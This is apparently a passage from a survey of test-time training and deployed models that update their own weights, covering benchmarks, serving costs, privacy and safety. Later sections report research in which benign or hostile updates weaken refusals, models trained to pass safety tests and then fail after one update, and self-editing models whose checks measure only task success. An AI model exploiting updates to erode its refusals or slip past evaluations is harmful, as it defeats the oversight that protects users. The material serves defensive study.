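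Without test-time training, the same 1-billion-parameter model solved about five puzzles instead of 29, although it had already been trained on synthetic ARC-style puzzles. On the full public set of 400 puzzles, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%, including the gain from voting over transformed copies. Applying the method to a stronger model gave 53.0%, and adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles gave about 62%, compared with 60.2% for the average person. The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 processor.

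*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, described test-time training as a dominant approach among systems built on language models and predicted that it would become the main way for such systems to improve on tasks outside their pre-training. Models that reason at length soon did better on these puzzles, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 82.8% on the public set, according to Akyürek and colleagues. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor from 2025, o3 solved 4%. These scores are from the first half of 2025 and understate what current models can do.

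### The same ten examples, in the prompt or in the weights

ARC does not separate the benefit of training very cleanly from that of the prompt, because the untrained model solved so few puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues also tested the model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, with ten solved examples of each. It answered 40.9% of questions correctly with no examples, 50.5% with the ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained on them. When it trained on the examples one at a time, without the others in the prompt, it answered 51.5% correctly.

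This is a fairer test of prompting than the one with GPT-2, since both methods used the same material. The extra 7.3 points required more computation, because the model trained on 40 shuffled orders of the examples. Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 tasks and fell by at least two points on two others. Matching brackets improved most, while accuracy on evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The model answered without writing out its reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether training would still help a model that reasons at length. Reasoning would probably help more with tasks like evaluating expressions, which can be done step by step.

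### Proofs checked by a computer

Many hard problems have no solved examples or useful neighbours. *Reinforcement learning* can still train a model on them if a program can score the model's attempts. The model makes many attempts, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can supply the score. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean's formal language. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes the next step and estimates how many steps remain, and a search algorithm explores the proposals. If every attempt on a hard theorem fails, AlphaProof has nothing to learn from, so at test time it trains on easier variants of the theorem.

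A Gemini model writes these variants, which include special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for a single theorem. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one, Lean checks the result, and the network trains on the successful attempts. Training continues until AlphaProof proves the original theorem or uses up its computing budget.

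Even a false variant is useful, because disproving it is also practice. The training is more likely to fail because the variants are too hard, or too different from the original problem, for practice on them to help. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem after two to three days of this training on each, but it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

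The table gives the share of problems that AlphaProof solved from past Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad, % | Putnam, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

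Hubert and colleagues present test-time training as a way to solve problems that more search often could not. The table doesn't establish this, because the longest training run used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, each tenfold increase in search raised the Olympiad score by about 4.1 points. At that rate, 500 TPU-days of search would have solved about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems. Test-time training beat both projections by only two to three points. Its true advantage could be larger, since search gains often level off, but measuring it would require a search with the same computing budget.

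### A majority vote in place of an answer key

Most questions have no proof checker, so *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own most common answer as the label. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question 64 times. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the weights are updated using these rewards. The researchers trained on all the questions in a benchmark together, so the model adapted to the whole test set rather than to one problem.

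A maths model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of maths questions. Its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A smaller model gained 45.4 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 16.8 points on the hardest.

Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer cleanly rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest level, the small model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, which would fit this explanation.

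At the start of training on the AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a lucky hit. Suppose the right answer is 5, and out of ten attempts, three give 7, one gives 5 and the other six each give a different wrong number. The majority answer, 7, is wrong, but those six attempts still correctly earn 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

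But this figure gives too favourable a picture, because the only answer that earns a reward on this question is a wrong one. A small calculation shows what follows. Let p_m be the probability that the model gives the majority answer and p_i the probability of some other answer i. If each answer has its own adjustable score, one step with learning rate η changes the scores by

majority answer: + η p_m (1 − p_m)

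any other answer: − η p_m p_i

If a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one at 35%, and one other answer at 25%, then with η = 1 the wrong answer rises to 49% after one step and 58% after two, while the right one falls to 29% and then 24%. The same self-reinforcement makes confidence-based adaptation collapse on image streams. The improvement on the AIME must therefore come mainly from questions where the majority was right, and from skills learned on those questions that improve later votes on the others.

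*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses outside tools to check answers before rewarding them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive labels only where agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Neither remedy is complete. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, so strong agreement does not guarantee a right answer.

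On every benchmark tested, single answers from the trained 7-billion-parameter model were right more often than a vote among 64 answers from the original model. This shows that training can make the model more accurate than its first labels. Training used more computation than the vote, though, since 80 passes through the AIME questions produced about 5,100 answers to each.

### Searching for one record-breaking solution

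*Learning to Discover at Test Time* does include a comparison with the same number of attempts. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains on one problem whose solutions a program can score on a continuous scale, such as the running time of a piece of code. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, 25,600 in all, and training updates a LoRA after each round. One run costs about $500.

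Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives attempt a, with score R(a), the weight

e^(βR(a)) / average of e^(βR) over the attempts

and makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose that three attempts score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each with the average, so it discourages the first, encourages the third and leaves the middle one alone. With β = 20, the weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so the update also discourages the middle attempt. The program adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one has little effect once improvements become tiny.

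The method also stores earlier solutions and asks the model to improve on them. It favours those that have led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The researchers tested the two parts separately on a competition to write fast code for a matrix operation used in predicting protein structures. The fastest human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Method, each with 25,600 attempts | Best time, microseconds |
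|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, but no reuse of earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, but no training | 2,061 |
| Reuse with ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,986 |
| Reuse with training that favours the best attempts | 1,203 |

Training alone barely helped. Reusing solutions produced most of the improvement, and adding training then moved the result from worse than the best human's to better. Each row is one run on one problem, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions. Versions with the same number of attempts also didn't use quite the same amount of computation, since training itself takes some.

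TTT-Discover's advantage varied between problems. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the aim is to lower an upper bound, the previous record was 0.380924. Independent attempts lowered it to 0.380906, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. TTT-Discover also set a record on one of two related inequalities. In a past programming contest on scheduling, it scored 848.4 million, enough for first place, against 772.4 million for independent attempts. For removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, it scored only slightly higher than an evolutionary search with a frozen model, 0.71 against 0.70, even though many of that search's attempts were cut off before they finished.

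An accurate score can still leave out part of what people want. The organisers of the code competition noted that the winning program stores some numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause numerical errors in full workloads. The biologist who reviewed the gene-activity method warned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insight. In its current form, TTT-Discover also needs scores that distinguish slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones, so it can't train on a problem where attempts simply pass or fail.

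## What changing weights means for a deployed system

A company serving a fixed model tests one set of weights before release and uses it for every request. If the weights change during use, requests need extra computation, different users may need different weights, and the model is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests.

### Extra work per input

The table collects costs from across the methods. The baselines differ between rows, so it shows a range and doesn't rank the methods.

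| Method | Training in use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | Ten steps per photo | 640 times as slow as plain classification, with 32 copies per step |
| Hidden-patch reconstruction | 20 steps per photo | 2,560 masked copies of each photo |
| The same on video | One step per frame | 4.1 seconds per frame, against 1.8 |
| Dynamic evaluation | Repeated steps while reading | 510 tokens per second, against 1,575 |
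| TTT-E2E | 128 steps per 128K tokens | Reads the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention |
| TTT layers in a video generator | Over 5,000 steps per pass through a one-minute video | 2.5 times as slow as attention within segments |
| Training on a puzzle's examples | Two passes over up to 250 exercises | About seven minutes per puzzle |
| TTT-Discover | 50 rounds of 512 attempts | About $500 per problem |
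| AlphaProof | Practice on variants of a theorem | 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem |

Training saves time only in TTT-E2E. In the other rows it adds time, and the last two make sense only when solving a single problem is very valuable.

### Why separate weights are awkward to serve

A server processes many requests together in a batch. With shared weights, the GPU loads each matrix once and multiplies it by the vectors of every request in the batch. If each request has its own matrix, the GPU has to load every one separately, and it uses each for only one token at a time while the model writes an answer. Loading the matrices then limits the speed, as it did for TTT layers with small chunks.

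In the 760-million-parameter model of Tandon and colleagues, the 88 million changing weights take up little memory for a single text. But a batch of 32 texts needs 32 copies, or 2.8 billion weights, almost four times as many as in the whole model.

LoRA makes the separate part much smaller. The server keeps the shared matrix W and computes

h = Wx + BAx

where B and A are the user's LoRA matrices, together called an *adapter*. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow side of B and A is 16, W has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) describes the basic choice. Adding BA into W costs nothing extra per token, but that copy of W can then serve only one adapter. Keeping BA separate adds a little arithmetic to every token and lets different users share a batch.

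Even when users share a model's weights, their adapters can't be applied in a single matrix multiplication, as the shared weights can, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that when adapters of different sizes share a batch, the smaller ones run more slowly. In tests reported in *Scute* (2026), batches that mixed four or five types of adapter took 5% to 17% longer to generate text than batches with LoRA alone.

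Adapters also take up storage. Each is usually around 1% of the size of its model, which in one example from *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* means 2 GB each, or 1 TB for 500. Adapters compete with cached keys and values for GPU memory, and loading one delays the first word of the answer. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that writing the answer is the harder phase to serve, because batches are larger and the lengths of the answers aren't known in advance.

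Operators can reduce these delays by loading adapters early. *MinT* (2026) kept between 369 and 550 very small adapters loaded while serving a 30-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Preparing new adapters before releasing them to users cut the 95th-percentile delay from 24.0 to 9.6 seconds, although the preparation took almost seven minutes. Operators can also compress adapters. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) represents hundreds of adapters with one set of shared factors and reports a 96-fold memory saving. On nine unfamiliar tasks, however, the compressed adapters scored 55.89 on a measure of text overlap, compared with 73.75 for individual adapters.

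All of this assumes that the adapter is already trained when the request arrives. With test-time training, the adapter doesn't exist until the server has read the request, so the server can't load it early the first time and must fit gradient steps between other users' requests.

The reset policy also affects caching. Servers often store the keys and values of text that many requests share, such as a company's standing instructions. If every session starts from the same weights, the same opening text produces the same updates, so the server can compute the result once and copy it. If users keep their updates between sessions, the server can reuse stored keys and values only up to the first layer that differs between users. In TTT-E2E, that layer is about three quarters of the way through the model.

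### When to discard the updates

An operator can reset the weights after each input, after each session, or never. If the operator never resets them, it matters whether each user has separate weights or everyone's inputs update the same ones.

| Policy | Performance | Privacy between users | Deletion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each input | Loses anything useful from earlier inputs | Nothing carries over if the reset works | No lasting weights to delete |
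| Reset after each session | Keeps gains within a session, but errors can build up in a long one | Safe if sessions have separate weights | Delete the session's weights and any saved copies |
| Never, separate weights per user | Errors can build up over months | Safe if the server never mixes up the weights | Delete that user's weights |
| Never, shared weights | Learns from everyone, but one bad update affects everyone | One user's text can influence answers to another | No simple way to remove one person's contribution |

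Confidence-based methods that never reset can collapse on long image streams. Language models have a similar problem when they train on their own writing. Luo and colleagues tested three TTT-E2E models on streams of 128K tokens, mostly written by the models. They compared keeping the updates with discarding them, and the model could read the generated text in both cases. Keeping the updates raised the loss on human-written text by an extra 3.01 nats in the model labelled 125 million parameters, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion. An increase of 0.40 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The damage hardly showed in the first 16K tokens, so a short test would have missed it.

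Most of the harm came from a feedback loop in which the model learned from text it had written itself. Having a frozen copy write the text while a second copy learned from it removed more than 98% of the harm in the two smaller models. Resetting the smallest model every eight chunks cut the gap at the end of the stream from 3.01 to 0.175 nats, but preserved only 44.1% of the benefit of training on real text. Fresh human text also helped, especially when it was spread evenly. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with human text left about 6% of the harm when the replacements were evenly spaced, compared with about 60% when they came in bursts. This suggests that carrying weight changes forward is safer in a conversation, where a person writes every few paragraphs, than in a long task an agent does alone.

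### What the weights reveal about a user

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that further training on text similar to the pre-training data lowered the loss by at most 0.015, yet membership inference became more accurate as training went on. Training that barely improves a model's performance can therefore still leave a detectable trace of the data. One test-time step would probably leave a fainter trace than those repeated passes through the data, but the result is a reason not to assume that small updates are private.

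*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites Veale, Binns and Edwards, who argue that a vulnerable model could itself count as personal data because attackers can sometimes recover training data from it. The paper calls for technical validation of the re-identification tests under the European Data Protection Board's anonymisation guidelines. Membership inference covers only part of the risk, because an attacker who holds the weights may be able to extract the training text itself.

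If regulators accept that argument, a deletion request could reach a user's saved weights as well as their chat history. Deleting a separate adapter is easy, but removing a user's influence from shared weights is much harder, because every later update started from weights that the user's data had already changed. Subtracting that user's update leaves its effect on the later ones in place. Removing the influence exactly means restoring a copy from before the user's first input and repeating everyone else's updates, which requires keeping everyone else's data.

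### Testing one model and running another

Two models that give identical answers to every question can behave differently after the same small update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers alone can guarantee good behaviour after even one gradient step on harmless data.

Two models that give the same output for every input can respond differently to the same training step. For example, a model with two weights and output w₂ × w₁ × x returns exactly x if both weights are 1 (model A), or if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 (model B). Suppose each model takes one gradient step on the example x = 1 with target 1.1, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. Model A's weights both become 1.01, and its output becomes 1.02. Model B's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its output becomes 2.00. The results differ because the gradient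 for each weight depends on the size of the other. Testing the models' outputs before the update could not have revealed this difference.

Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty and then fail them after one harmless update. Because the models were trained to fail this way, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

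Ordinary fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a chat model comply with more harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of such requests before LoRA training on general instruction data, and with 34% to 59% afterwards.

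How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Among the LoRA versions of seven models, all 21 trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, had weaker refusals. Training on maths and medical questions mostly left refusals unchanged, but maths problems weakened them by 23 to 35 points in one model. Retraining the whole model did more harm than LoRA. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points, so an operator can't fully predict the effect from the data and the settings.

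*RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial losses of safety after ordinary LoRA training on the same maths problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals survived that training in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The training recipes and safety measures differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to assume that training on maths is safe.

The damage seems to affect the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the original models' internal activations, and it still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions. The separation shrank only at the last token before the answer, and most where refusals had weakened most. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation and argues that it explains both why refusals break easily and why they can recover readily.

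### Refusals after test-time updates

These fine-tuning runs took 200 steps on 1,600 examples, far more than most test-time methods use on one input, but about two fifths of the typical rise in harmful answers came within the first 25 steps. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested test-time training itself. They trained the model for one to ten steps on the user's request, generated ten answers, and then restored the original weights. They counted a request as a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful.

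Training on the request alone, with no attempt to manipulate the model, raised the average failure rate from 4% to 17%. The rate rose from 2% to 24% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 2% to 38% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but stayed at about 2% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a commercial fine-tuning service, the same procedure had no effect on either of the two models tested.

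The evidence for a general loss of safety is weaker than it looks from the averages. The test had only 50 requests, so each accounts for two percentage points, and the figure for each model is the highest across several step counts. Gemma 7B, for example, rose from 10% to 18% after one step but was at 6% to 8% after two or more. Because the requests were themselves harmful, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains on a long harmless document and then receives a harmful request, which is the situation operators of document-reading models would face most often.

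Because the model trains on the user's text, hostile inputs can steer how it adapts. When attackers could supply material for the update, average failure rates rose to 95% in one setting and 93% in another. Larger model size gave much less protection here, and a 120-billion-parameter model on the commercial service had a 100% failure rate. Resetting the weights after each answer limits how long the change lasts, but the model gives the harmful answer before the reset.

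Antonelli and colleagues also built a detector for hostile updates. The operator keeps a private set of harmful answers and checks whether an update has made them more probable. On four models, the detector flagged every hostile update in the test set and at most 2% of harmless ones. An attacker who knew or guessed the private set could probably evade it, but the researchers did not test that. They consider the detector a first step.

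### Limits, checks and rollback

Some methods restrict what an update can change. TTT-E2E freezes some layers, and *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning. Neither restriction guarantees that the whole model remains safe, because the changed part still affects the output.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rounding in compressed models to update their weights. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, each standing for a range of values. If the code for 0.30 covers 0.25 to 0.35, an update can move the weight anywhere within that range and it will still round to the same code. The update is stored in a separate file, so the operator can subtract it and recover the released model exactly. On published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a set of new facts.

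Over six successive tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 to 0.376. To restore its ability to learn, Liu and colleagues had to issue a new version of the file after every second task, with about a third of its codes changed. They don't claim that the original safety tests apply to the updated model. They see "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release, because every benchmark report and outside review refers to the exact file that was tested.

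Another approach, which Luo and colleagues call *Settlement*, tests each update on separate human-written text and keeps it only if it passes. In the two smaller models, this left average gaps of 0.07 and −0.02 nats while preserving the benefit of training on real text. However, the test measures text prediction, so it could still accept an update that weakened the model's refusals.

Checking refusals takes longer. The test set of Cao and colleagues has 288 harmful requests, with answers of up to 128 tokens, so one run can generate almost 37,000 tokens. That is too many to repeat after each update if a model updates every 1,000 tokens. The detector of Antonelli and colleagues needs much less computation because it scores prepared answers instead of generating new ones, so it is a more realistic check for each update. Full tests make more sense for updates that will last for days or reach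 many users.

For those longer-lived updates, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a growing set of tests based on past failures, a trial on a small share of traffic, and automatic rollback. Such checks slow improvement, so the paper suggests stricter ones for systems that can do more damage. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the tests should cover the complete system as it will run and be separate from the scores used to select the update.

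Whether an update looks harmful also depends on what it is compared with. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, compares each update with the version already in use. In 12 runs with one planner, scores in simulated driving fell and stayed down, while a standard measure of forgetting showed no detectable change. Overly strict checks can also reject useful updates, so *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) argues that researchers should measure what the checks block as well as the mistakes they let through.

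Most of this is still a proposal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds little direct evidence on automatically re-certifying models that keep changing, and warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived".

### A fixed model can fail too

Changing a deployed model carries risks, but these should be compared with the risks of leaving it alone. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning, and that a thoroughly tested fixed system is not the safer choice. As the world changes, it argues, a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. The fog and noise experiments support the claim that fixed systems get worse, because fixed classifiers lost much of their accuracy in them.

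Leaving new information in the prompt isn't necessarily safer than training on it. Luo and colleagues gave a small model degraded text that another run had generated. Reading it without any updates raised the loss on real text by 1.61 nats, because the bad text stayed in the attention window. Updating on it added another 2.27 nats. Text eventually leaves the attention window or the operator clears it, whereas an update lasts until the weights are reset.

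The case for updating a deployed model's weights depends on the system. It is strong for a camera in changing weather and weaker for a chatbot that can look up current facts, particularly if the updates can make the chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What developers and regulators say

Some developers want learning after release to become normal. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, a company that the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton founded with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations of it always need updating. Sutton is also confident that networks' tendency to forget old skills is "totally curable", but experiments on long streams show that much remains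 to be solved.

Rules for AI often assume that a model stays the same after evaluation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine such rules, because a safe model might become unsafe if malicious users feed it bad data or if it accidentally loses its safety training. The paper suggests monitoring models after release as one response.

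The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes systems that may adapt after deployment in its definition of an AI system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, must show that a system meets the requirements before release, and again after a *substantial modification*. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 43 says that changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification, provided that the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

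This fits bounded updates better than open-ended ones. A provider could document the update rule, the weights it may change, the reset policy and the performance limits. It is unclear whether that would be enough for a model whose weights depend on each user's text, since nobody can list the resulting models in advance. Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. In the loop that Luo and colleagues measured, outputs shaped later training, although they measured prediction loss instead of bias.

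Many chatbots fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if, as a rough guide, the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A few gradient steps per request use far less than that, even though Cao and colleagues found that 200 steps can be enough to weaken refusals.

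### Models that edit their own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated a different way for a model to change itself. Test-time training follows a fixed rule, whereas in self-editing the model examines its own failures, writes code that changes chosen weights, and tests the result. The software prevents the model from using gradients or optimisers.

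In an earlier experiment described in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a leading language model changed 131,072 weights in a small Qwen model, about 0.016% of the total, and raised its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly.

Fan and colleagues had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters edit itself. Over eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It made the same change to one setting in every linear-attention layer, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. The model may therefore have become better at finishing its answers without becoming better at mathematics. Of the smaller models, the 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, the 4-billion version broke itself in testing and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion version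 submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), from the same group, applies the method to an agent that does household tasks in a text simulation. The agent spends its "nights" looking for faults in its record of the day. It keeps an edit only if the edited version does better than the unchanged one on practice tasks held back until the end. Over four nights it kept one edit, which raised the share of tasks completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. The night that produced this edit took 7.7 hours on the single GPU that serves the agent. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), each improved model writes the next edit, which is kept only if it passes tests hidden from the editing model.

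Self-editing avoids much of the serving problem. It produces one new set of weights for all users, so ordinary batching works and answering requires no extra training. The operator can also run the full safety tests on an edit before releasing it, which is impractical for thousands of temporary models. But a bad edit would affect every user until somebody noticed. The checks in these experiments measured task success, so an edit that improved maths scores but weakened refusals could pass them. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, and having a person approve it before use.
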